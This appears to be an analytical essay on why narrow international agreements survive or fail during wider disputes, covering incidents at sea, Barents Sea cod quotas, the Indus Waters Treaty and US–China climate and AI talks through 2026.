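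If an American captain thought a Soviet ship had broken the rules, he reported it to his own navy, which could complain to the Soviet navy through the naval attachés at the embassies. Officers from both sides also met every year to review the incidents. They discussed seamanship, mostly out of public view, so an admiral could accept that a captain had behaved badly without his government having to make a political concession. The United States and China later held maritime safety talks modelled on this agreement.

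The navies kept the channel open through the invasion of Afghanistan, the pipeline sanctions and the destruction of the Korean airliner, although a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany did delay the 1985 review. The channel also did not stop all dangerous behaviour. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian jets made mock attacks on an American destroyer in the Baltic in 2016.

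Either government could have left with six months' notice. Neither did, probably because leaving would have put its own crews in more danger, and because staying didn't require it to give up any ships, secrets or territory.

### Barents Sea cod

Norway and the Soviet Union began managing their shared fish stocks in the mid-1970s, while they still disagreed about who controlled parts of the Barents Sea. Each year a joint commission sets a total catch for cod and haddock, which the two countries split equally after setting aside a share for other countries. Each also lets the other's boats fish in its waters.

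The largest cod are in Norwegian waters, and many of the young ones are in Russian waters. Jørgensen (2026), in *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet*, describes the result as a kind of "balance of terror". If cooperation collapsed, Russian boats would expect to lose access to the big fish. They could respond by catching more of the young fish, which would damage the stock that both countries depend on. Each country can therefore hurt the other through the fishery, without using tariffs or sanctions.

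Norway froze most institutional cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but exempted fisheries. When it adopted the European Union's ban on Russian ships in its ports, it exempted fishing vessels, and later limited them to three ports. The limit had little effect on Russia, because those ports had already handled more than 90 percent of the Russian-caught fish landed in Norway. Between 2022 and 2024 the two countries also agreed to cut the cod quota by 20, 20 and 25 percent, although such cuts are hard to agree on even for friendly countries.

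The carve-out did not cover every Russian trawler. In July 2025 Norway joined EU sanctions on two Russian trawler companies, Norebo and Murman Seafood, over suspected spying near undersea cables and military sites. The companies deny it. Their ships lost access to Norwegian ports immediately and to new fishing licences from 2026. Together the two companies caught 40 to 50 percent of Russia's Barents Sea cod, according to Russian sources that Jørgensen cites.

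In August the head of Russia's fisheries agency, Ilya Shestakov, gave Norway a month to reconsider its sanctions. If it didn't, he said, Russia would close its waters to Norwegian boats and set catches in open parts of the Barents Sea according to its own interests. The official record of the meeting, published in December, was milder than his threat, and Shestakov let the deadline pass. On 18 December the two countries agreed on a 2026 cod quota of 285,000 tonnes, 16 percent lower than the year before. Norway kept its sanctions, and Kommersant's *И рыбку съесть, и за стол переговоров сесть* reports that Russia dropped the idea of banning Norwegian boats in retaliation.

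Jørgensen thinks Russia backed down to keep its access to Norwegian waters and to keep the EU out of the Barents Sea. Russian fishing companies had urged diplomacy. But Russia withdrew from some of the work between the yearly meetings, including a group that compares data to detect overfishing. In High North News' *Russia Downscales Parts of Fisheries Cooperation*, the Norwegian fisheries minister said joint work on control, statistics and research had shrunk. Russia kept the limits but reduced the checks on compliance, as it did with New START.

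The quota system was still working in late 2026. In October the commission met in Istanbul, its first in-person meeting in several years, and raised the 2027 cod quota to 325,000 tonnes, according to Interfax's *Россия и Норвегия на 14% увеличили квоту на вылов трески*. Norebo had sued for its licences, but an Oslo court ruled that the fisheries agreement does not prevent Norway from applying sanctions, as TASR's *Ruský konglomerát Norebo prehral súd v Nórsku o práva na rybolov* reported on 19 November. Under Norwegian law, at least, Norway could therefore sanction the companies without breaking its agreement with Russia.

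### How the Indus treaty worked

When Britain divided India in 1947, the new border cut across a single irrigation system. The World Bank mediated for most of the 1950s. The resulting treaty gave India the three eastern rivers, the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi, and gave Pakistan the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 80 percent of the water. The western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory before reaching Pakistan, and India may use them in limited ways, such as for run-of-river power plants, which generate electricity from the river's flow and store little water.

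Each country appoints an engineer as commissioner. The two form the Permanent Indus Commission, which has to meet at least once a year, exchange river data and inspect works. If they cannot settle a technical question, it can go to a neutral expert, and legal disputes go to a court of arbitration. The World Bank helps appoint the expert and the arbitrators. It also organized foreign funding for Pakistan's new canals and dams, but it never promised to enforce the treaty.

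India kept paying its share of those costs during the 1965 war, and the treaty also survived the wars of 1971 and 1999. Neither country left the treaty when India raised tariffs on Pakistani goods to 200 percent in February 2019 and Pakistan suspended trade that August. The two countries traded little, so this was a milder test than the wars.

The arrangement was weakening before 2025. India suspended commission meetings for several months after a militant attack in 2016. It asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023, and the commission had not met since May 2022. Pakistan was also challenging the designs of two Indian power plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India wanted a neutral expert to decide, and Pakistan wanted a court. The World Bank eventually let both processes proceed, but India refused to recognize the court.

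### India puts the treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. Pakistan answered that it would treat any attempt to stop its water as an "act of war" (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). The two countries fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire that followed did not restore the treaty.

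India's condition was tactical linkage, because the division of a river has no effect on whether militants cross a border. But India also had other reasons to want a different treaty, including its growing demand for electricity, so it might not return to the old terms even if Pakistan met the condition on terrorism.

#### What the court decided

The court of arbitration sits in The Hague, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration serves as its secretariat. In June 2025 the court ruled that it could still hear Pakistan's case despite India's announcement. In August it held that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers, as Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award* reports. In May 2026 it ruled on how much water the Indian plants may store.

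On 31 August 2026 the court in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remained fully in force. According to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive*, the court found that "abeyance" does not appear in the treaty and has no established meaning in international treaty law. The judges therefore considered whether India could suspend or terminate the treaty alone, and concluded that it could not, because the treaty continues until both countries replace or end it with another treaty.

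The court then considered grounds that India had mentioned in public. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* lists them as sovereignty, an alleged serious breach by Pakistan, terrorism, changes in population and technology, climate change and armed conflict. The judges accepted none. They also found that Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate, and that letters between the governments suggested Pakistan had been willing to discuss changes.

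In a separate order, the court barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which the court expects around July 2027. It refused some of the other measures Pakistan had requested, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026).

India rejected the entire ruling, arguing that the court is illegal because the World Bank should not have allowed a court and an expert to examine the same dispute at once. India never took part in the proceedings, so its lawyers did not defend its decision to hold the treaty in abeyance. The unanimous ruling strengthens Pakistan's legal position, but the court cannot make India comply.

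#### What stopped in practice

*Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that India stopped sharing the river data that the treaty requires. But in August 2025 it warned Pakistan of floods through its embassy instead of the commission. India also began work to increase the storage capacity of two power plants in Kashmir, which Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) describes as the first tangible step outside the treaty.

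The western rivers still flow into Pakistan because India has too little storage on them to hold back most of the water, and building enough would take years. However, even small reservoirs can change when water arrives, and a farmer may lose a crop if the water needed for sowing comes two weeks late. Without Indian data, Pakistan has less warning of such a change and cannot easily tell whether India or the weather caused it.

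The positions had not moved by October 2026, when Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged.

### What explains the difference?

| Possible cause | Antarctica | Incidents at sea | Barents cod | Indus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared physical resource | Not yet exploited on land | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low stakes | Mostly | No, since a collision could start a crisis | No | No |
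| Professional officials | Scientists and diplomats | Naval officers | Marine scientists and fisheries officials | Engineers |
| Outside guarantor | No | No | No | World Bank, with few powers |
| High cost of exit | For most members | For both navies | For both countries | For Pakistan much more than for India |

A shared resource gives two countries something to cooperate about, but it can also give one of them a way to harm the other. Cod swim between Norwegian and Russian waters, so each country can harm the other's catch. On the Indus river system, India is upstream of Pakistan, so Pakistan cannot respond to an Indian dam by withholding water from India.

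Low stakes may have helped the Antarctic Treaty last, but they cannot explain why the Indus Waters Treaty lasted 65 years, because that treaty protects the water supply of about 80 percent of Pakistan's farms.

All four agreements, including the one that failed, relied on professional officials, so having such officials is not enough for a treaty to survive. They help with small disputes, such as one over a reckless captain or the size of a fishing net. But they need permission to meet, and the Indus commissioners lost it.

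The Indus treaty was also the only one of the four with an outside sponsor. In the 1960s the World Bank had real influence, because it and Western donors were paying for construction and India depended heavily on foreign aid. By 2025 that influence was mostly gone. Jamaat Ali Shah, a former Pakistani Indus commissioner, told Bhutta that India was building its dams with its own money. The Bank's president said in May 2025 that the Bank was only a facilitator.

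How much a party would lose by leaving is the explanation that best fits the four cases. It also helps explain the timing of India's decision, because India had less to lose by leaving as it grew richer, while the benefits of new dams rose. In the repeated game described earlier, the treaty was self-enforcing for Pakistan but no longer for India.

This explanation can easily become circular, however. Anyone who knows that India left can conclude that it had little to lose by leaving. Before 2025 an analyst could reasonably have thought it had a lot to lose, given the risk of war with a nuclear-armed neighbour and the damage to India's reputation. The explanation is useful only if analysts can estimate the losses in advance, by asking what each side would physically lose in the first year and whether the other could retaliate within the subject the treaty covers. By that test, even before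 2025 India had less reason to stay in its treaty than Norway or Russia had to stay in theirs.

### Selection bias

These cases are well known largely because the agreements lasted, so it is risky to draw lessons from what they share. Suppose 100 narrow treaties each have a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year, whatever their design. After 50 years, about eight would remain (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). A researcher who studied only those eight might find that most had technical commissions and regular meetings, and credit these for their survival, although the 92 that collapsed could have had them too.

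Narrow agreements that failed are easy to find. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine agreed, through the United Nations and Turkey, to let Ukrainian grain ships cross the Black Sea during the war. The arrangement was narrow, had two outside sponsors and fed people in third countries, but Russia left after a year, complaining that promises to ease its own food and fertilizer exports had not been kept.

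Russia shares the mackerel of the north-east Atlantic with Norway and several other European countries. It raised its 2026 quota to 67,548 tonnes, and the other members of the regional fisheries body responded by limiting Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. Russia objected to the limit. It can catch mackerel on the high seas, so losing access to its neighbours' waters would probably hurt it less than it would with cod. Norway and Russia are parties to both disputes, so comparing the two is better evidence than the cod agreement's long life alone that the harm from leaving a treaty helps keep it in place.

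A fairer test would start with every narrow agreement in force between two countries on the day a crisis begins, then count how many still work a few years later. The list has to be complete because two countries may keep one agreement working while another is in abeyance. On 1 January 2026, with their water treaty in abeyance, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites, as they had every year since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites. Each has sites that the other could strike, and sending the list takes almost no effort.

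## Could US–China climate cooperation be kept apart from other disputes?

From 2021 the United States tried to keep climate talks with China separate from other disputes. China rejected this separation in principle but kept talking while the United States maintained tariffs and banned some Chinese solar products. China broke off the talks over Taiwan in August 2022 and resumed them about three months later. The cooperation ended in 2025 because Donald Trump rejected American climate policy itself. Economic conflict therefore did less damage than China's warnings suggested, although the talks required little of either side.

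### Kerry's "standalone issue"

In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national climate targets in Beijing while their governments were quarrelling over hacking and the South China Sea. The announcement helped prepare the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own emissions target. Donald Trump said in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, a year before he put his first large tariffs on Chinese goods, so the trade war did not end that partnership.

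President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and appointed John Kerry as his climate envoy. At a briefing on 27 January, transcribed by the White House (2021), Kerry called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "compartmentalize". He said China produced about 30 percent of the world's emissions and the United States about 15 percent. He also promised that disputes such as the theft of intellectual property would "never be traded" for progress on climate.

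China answered the next day. Spokesman Zhao Lijian said that cooperation in specific areas depended on the relationship as a whole, unlike flowers that "can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

Some Americans also objected to keeping climate cooperation separate from other disputes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized* records an exchange in which Representative Michael McCaul asked how Kerry would keep slave labour out of the American response to climate change. Kerry agreed there was a problem, because the administration believed that Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, were being forced to make some solar panels. A decision on those panels would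 affect both human rights and the cost of cutting emissions, so no one could separate the two completely.

### The oasis and the desert

In June 2021 the United States banned imports from Hoshine, a Chinese maker of silicon for solar panels, and restricted exports to other Chinese solar companies. The next month, Chinese officials gave visiting Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman two lists of complaints. The Diplomat (2021) reports that the officials wanted Washington to revoke sanctions on Chinese leaders and drop its request to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive detained in Canada.

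Foreign Minister Wang Yi added three "bottom lines" for the United States: it must not try to subvert China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty, especially over Taiwan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi*, 2021). On development, he called for an end to all unilateral sanctions, high tariffs and the "technology blockade".

Kerry went to Tianjin for climate talks at the start of September, and Wang spoke to him by video. Wang said Washington wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but if deserts surrounded it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that Wang told Kerry to respond to the lists and bottom lines.

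Wang's remark describes spillover if read as a prediction, but it was also linkage, because his government could decide whether the prediction came true and he attached demands to it. Richard Nixon had been ambiguous in the same way with the Soviet ambassador in 1969.

The demands differed in how closely they related to climate. Beijing wanted Washington to lift the solar sanctions in exchange for more climate cooperation, according to Dou (2021). This was at least partly substantive linkage, because banning cheap panels makes a country's own emissions cuts more expensive. Kerry passed the complaint on to Washington, and the Washington Examiner criticized him for it in *John Kerry echoes China's argument that human rights sanctions threaten climate talks*. The demand about Meng was tactical linkage, since her extradition had no bearing on emissions. Kerry told reporters that climate was "not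 a geostrategic weapon", as The Garden Island's *US envoy Kerry says China crucial to handling climate crisis* (2021) reports.

Washington kept the solar sanctions, but in November the two governments still issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, promising to work together on methane and other subjects. China had obtained one item on its lists by then, because American prosecutors had reached an agreement in September that let Meng go home. The White House denied making a deal with China. Her release may have improved the mood, but China had won none of its main demands on trade.

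### Eight channels in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory, and its embassy in Washington said it had warned well in advance that a visit would disrupt cooperation, according to China Daily. President Biden had publicly said the American military thought the trip was a bad idea, but he could not order the leader of another branch of government to cancel it.

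China began large military exercises around Taiwan on 4 August and fired missiles over the island, OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) reports. The next day it announced eight measures against the United States, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists:

- It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air.
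- It suspended cooperation on illegal immigrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and illegal drugs, as well as the climate talks.

The climate talks stopped less than 100 days before COP27, the next UN climate conference. *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says* (Hou, 2022) reports that China's climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua, said the two governments had been about to start implementing their two joint statements of 2021. Kerry argued that the suspension "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". John Podesta, a former Obama adviser quoted by E&E News, thought that other countries would keep trying to make progress but that negotiations would be much harder.

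The suspension had no obvious effect on either country's domestic policy. Eleven days later, Biden signed the largest climate law in American history. When the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, urged China on Twitter to follow and to resume the talks, its foreign ministry replied, "Can the U.S. deliver?" According to the Los Angeles Times' *China and U.S. are sparring over climate on Twitter* (2022), the ministry suggested that Washington pay what rich countries had promised poorer ones for climate measures and lift the solar sanctions. Solar trade had not caused the suspension, but China was now raising it in the argument over resuming the talks.

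### From Bali to Sunnylands

On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed its broadest controls yet on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 14 November, Biden and Xi met in Bali and agreed that senior officials would resume work on climate and other subjects. A dispute over Taiwan had interrupted the talks, and the leaders revived them while the technology conflict was worsening. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) notes that the two countries' trade and technology disputes were unresolved.

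Kerry and Xie had already been talking at COP27, without agendas, notes or decisions. They needed a signal from Bali before they could make the talks formal, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. Neither government officially announced that the suspension was over.

Progress was slow. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and relations worsened again. When Kerry visited Beijing that July, CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* could see no visible progress on climate since the suspension. He and Xie met again in early November at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the two governments published the result. In the text, Kerry and Xie (2023), in *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the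 Climate Crisis*, the two countries agreed to:

- start a working group on climate action in the 2020s, led by the two envoys
- support a global effort to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030
- begin technical work on methane immediately
- aim for at least five large projects each to capture carbon dioxide by 2030
- set targets for 2035 that would cover their whole economies and all greenhouse gases

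The 2035 promise was probably the most important for China, whose earlier target for peak emissions covered only carbon dioxide. The statement set no date for ending coal power and did not mention tariffs, sanctions or Taiwan. In many of its sentences, the countries only "intend" to do something, so either side could do very little without clearly breaking its word. That made the statement easier to keep during a dispute, but its survival is therefore weaker evidence that climate cooperation can be kept apart from other disputes.

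### Did trade measures on solar panels matter?

Xie himself provides some of the best evidence that the solar sanctions did not stop the talks. In his August 2022 interview he complained that the sanctions had harmed the atmosphere for cooperation and slowed renewable energy worldwide. But he also called the envoys' exchanges before Pelosi's visit "smooth with remarkable results", and the longer record mostly supports him.

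| Date | US measure | Climate diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | Duties on Chinese solar cells and panels, later widened | Joint announcement, November 2014 |
| 2018 | 30 percent tariff on most imported panels and a further 25 percent on Chinese ones | Trump has already rejected the Paris Agreement |
| June 2021 | Ban on imports from Hoshine | Tianjin talks in September; Glasgow declaration in November |
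| June 2022 | Ban on goods from Xinjiang unless importers prove that no forced labour was involved | Envoys keep talking until August |
| September 2024 | Tariff on Chinese solar cells doubled to 50 percent | Working group meets in Beijing that month |

In June 2022 Biden also suspended new duties for two years on solar panels from four South-East Asian countries, where Chinese companies had many factories. He mainly wanted to help American builders of solar farms, but the suspension reduced the harm to the Chinese companies just as the Xinjiang ban took effect.

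The record cannot show what China would have offered without the trade measures. In 2021 China linked the amount of cooperation to the solar sanctions, and it might have set stronger targets or joined more projects if Washington had lifted them. There is good evidence that trade conflict did not stop the talks, but it may still have made them less productive.

### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement again, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He did not replace the American climate envoy, who was supposed to help lead the Sunnylands working group. In November 2025 the United States sent no senior delegation to the UN climate conference in Brazil, although Governor Gavin Newsom of California went. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* counts Newsom's October 2023 visit to China among the contacts leading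 up to the statement.

Trump had already abandoned climate cooperation with China when he raised tariffs on most Chinese goods above 100 percent in April 2025, so the tariffs cannot explain why it ended. The trade truce he and Xi reached that October did not bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement. His government did not regard climate change as a shared danger, so the United States no longer had a policy of climate cooperation to protect from the trade dispute.

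China kept part of the Sunnylands bargain without the United States. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The target covered the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, but many climate analysts thought the cut was too small to meet the temperature goals that the two countries had also endorsed. China makes most of the world's solar panels and had its own reasons to set a target, so the American withdrawal removed only some of its motives.

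### Nuclear talks and arms sales to Taiwan

China similarly suspended arms control talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons on 6 November 2023, their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said Beijing would hold off on another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the ministry as saying the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere".

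The arms sales do not fully explain the timing, because Washington had also approved arms for Taiwan in August 2023, less than three months before the dialogue. By January 2024, a White House official was publicly urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing nuclear risk, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that disappointing talks between the two countries' experts may also have contributed. China had never wanted to discuss limits on its much smaller arsenal, so the sales may have given it a convenient reason to stop the talks.

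China suspended the military maritime talks for much longer than the climate talks. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024 after a gap of more than two years, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. The American and Soviet navies kept similar meetings going through most of their crises, but China objects to American forces operating near its coast at all. In June 2023 its defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid incidents was for those forces to stay away. China may therefore see some advantage in leaving American commanders worried about accidents.

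Once restored, however, the maritime talks continued while the nuclear talks were suspended. The two militaries met in Qingdao in November 2024 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024), and again in April and November 2025, during the worst year of the tariff conflict. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) reports that it hosted another meeting in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026. China therefore chose which channels to close over Taiwan, and it kept the maritime talks open despite the tariff conflict.

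### Cheap punishment or lost trust?

Critics see these suspensions as a punishment that does Beijing little harm. In August 2022 China restricted some trade with Taiwan, including imports of fruit and fish, but left its far larger trade with the United States alone. It mostly closed channels that Washington valued more than Beijing did. For example, the United States badly wanted Chinese help against fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. China could also stop talking to Kerry and still take part in UN climate negotiations, as its officials said it would.

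A government that suspends talks can later seek concessions for resuming them. When Biden and Xi met in November 2023, they agreed to resume drug cooperation and military contacts and to begin talks on AI. The next day, the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist. The drug talks come close to the bargaining that George Shultz feared linkage would encourage. But China had complained since 2020 that the blacklisting harmed cooperation on drugs, so it could argue that Washington had created the problem.

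Chinese commentators argue that governments need political trust before they can cooperate. An unnamed expert told China Daily that trust was a "fundamental premise", that Pelosi's visit had destroyed some of it, and that damage in other areas was therefore inevitable. In the same article, Zhang Jianyu, who heads a research institute, denied that Beijing placed little value on climate cooperation. He thought that including it in the countermeasures, alongside military talks, showed that China considered it a cornerstone of the relationship.

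China had rejected separation since January 2021 and warned Washington before it acted, so it did not invent the argument for the occasion. But cooperation does not strictly require trust. The Bali meeting came five weeks after the chip controls, when there was little trust, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties while planning for war with each other. In November 2022 Kerry and Xie were already willing to talk but lacked their leaders' permission, which China could withhold whenever it wanted to protest about Taiwan.

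Beijing also had reason to doubt that the United States would keep its climate promises under another president. The Asia Society reported this doubt during Biden's term, and Trump confirmed it in 2025 by ordering a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. A Chinese promise never to suspend the talks would not have prevented either withdrawal, because neither grew out of a dispute with China over Taiwan or trade.

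## Do US–China talks on AI now move with the trade dispute?

In 2026 the United States and China began discussing AI safety at the same summits as tariffs and rare earths, and partly through the same officials. The AI talks advanced while the trade truce held, which suggests a connection, but no economic shock has clearly stopped them. The best test so far came in November, when Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi, and the two still discussed AI. But they had agreed on so little in detail that China had little to withhold in protest.

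### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start official AI talks in November 2023, a month after Washington had tightened its chip export controls. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and White House security staff represented the United States, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, especially the chip controls. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods.

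On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later the United States widened its chip controls again. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment.

China did not disown the nuclear statement and had little reason to. The statement required no meetings or spending, and disowning it would have alarmed other countries as well as the United States by suggesting that machines might launch Chinese missiles.

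### The trade war and truce of 2025

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own to 125 percent and began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. The two governments cut the tariffs in May but quarrelled again in the autumn over export controls.

On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called this a "global supply-chain power grab", according to The Standard's *Bessent blast Chinas rare earths curbs urge Beijing not to implement them*. Trump threatened to add another 100 percent to the tariffs.

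Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended its October controls and, until 27 November 2026, its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Both governments had defended their controls on national security grounds, but each suspended some of them in exchange for the other doing the same. This was linkage, although most of the American chip controls stayed in place.

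The two governments appear to have held no official AI talks in 2025, so the trade war had none to interrupt. The truce did not immediately lead to talks, and more than six months passed before Washington announced an AI initiative with China. The delay may just reflect the leaders' calendar, since Bessent was already predicting up to four Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year*, 2025).

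### The agreements of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that during the visit Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead". The leaders also created a Board of Trade, to manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS judged that Beijing was trying to extend the truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

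Washington was still adding controls. That same month it moved to close a loophole that let the overseas units of Chinese companies obtain restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Plans for AI talks continued. In July, when Reuters reported that an official dialogue was in preparation, Chinese commentators still expected the United States to tighten its controls (Asia Times, 2026).

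The next round of preparation took place during the trade talks. On 20 September Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York to discuss economic issues. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel, a direct line the two governments would use to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks.

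Xi then came to Washington for a summit on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the results. On AI, the two countries:

- established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November
- agreed to set up the incident channel

The same fact sheet announced that they had agreed on recommendations to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. It also said that work on rare earth shortages was continuing. Ng reports that the leaders had by then extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the plan for an AI channel.

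AI and trade shared a summit, senior negotiators and a published list of results. The published terms did not make either conditional on the other, so the two were linked only in the looser sense of being discussed together. China may still have seen the AI dialogue as one of the concessions needed for a calmer trade relationship, but there is no public evidence of such a bargain.

Neither government has published a text for the channel. Berkowitz says it is unclear what kinds of incident would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably assign technical staff. Until they do, a trade dispute could delay the channel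 but not interrupt it, because it would not yet be working.

### The November chip rule

On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's most powerful chips in overseas data centres, which they had been free to do in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc reports that the rule also requires a licence to ship top chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

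This could be a large loss for Chinese AI companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The effect depends on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule.

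China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, meaning the trade truce. It promised countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks. The ministry was treating chips and the truce as one subject, but reports of its statement mention no threat to the AI dialogue.

#### Did the November round take place?

Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. According to China's account, reported by The Straits Times, they promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi also said they should manage any disagreement they could not resolve immediately, to keep it from escalating.

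This meeting may have been the exchange that the White House had promised by November, depending on what the promise meant. The Korea Times took the promise to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange took place as part of a conversation in which Trump also wanted to discuss farm sales, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for AI officials.

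Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But reports of his interview after the summit describe an understanding about human control of military AI and no exchange about testing.

Trade officials were busier, and held the first Board of Trade meeting by video on 13 November. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a week after the chip rule, to discuss product regulation and market access. The chip dispute had not stopped even the trade talks, so it is unlikely to explain why the AI dialogue produced so little. The technical and legal work that Triolo described is a more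 likely reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested another at a panel that VOA covered. He said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicated any cooperation, and that the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship would allow.

Neither government seems to have published details of the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump announced after the summit. The next clear step came in trade. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before the suspension would have lapsed.

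### Did economic shocks move the AI talks?

| Economic shock | State of AI diplomacy | Did it move? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024: higher US tariffs on Chinese cars, chips and other goods | Geneva talks on the same day | The talks went ahead, but no second round followed |
| December 2024: wider US chip controls, then China's mineral ban | Nuclear statement about two weeks old | No visible change |
| April 2025: tariffs above 100 percent | No official talks | Nothing to interrupt |
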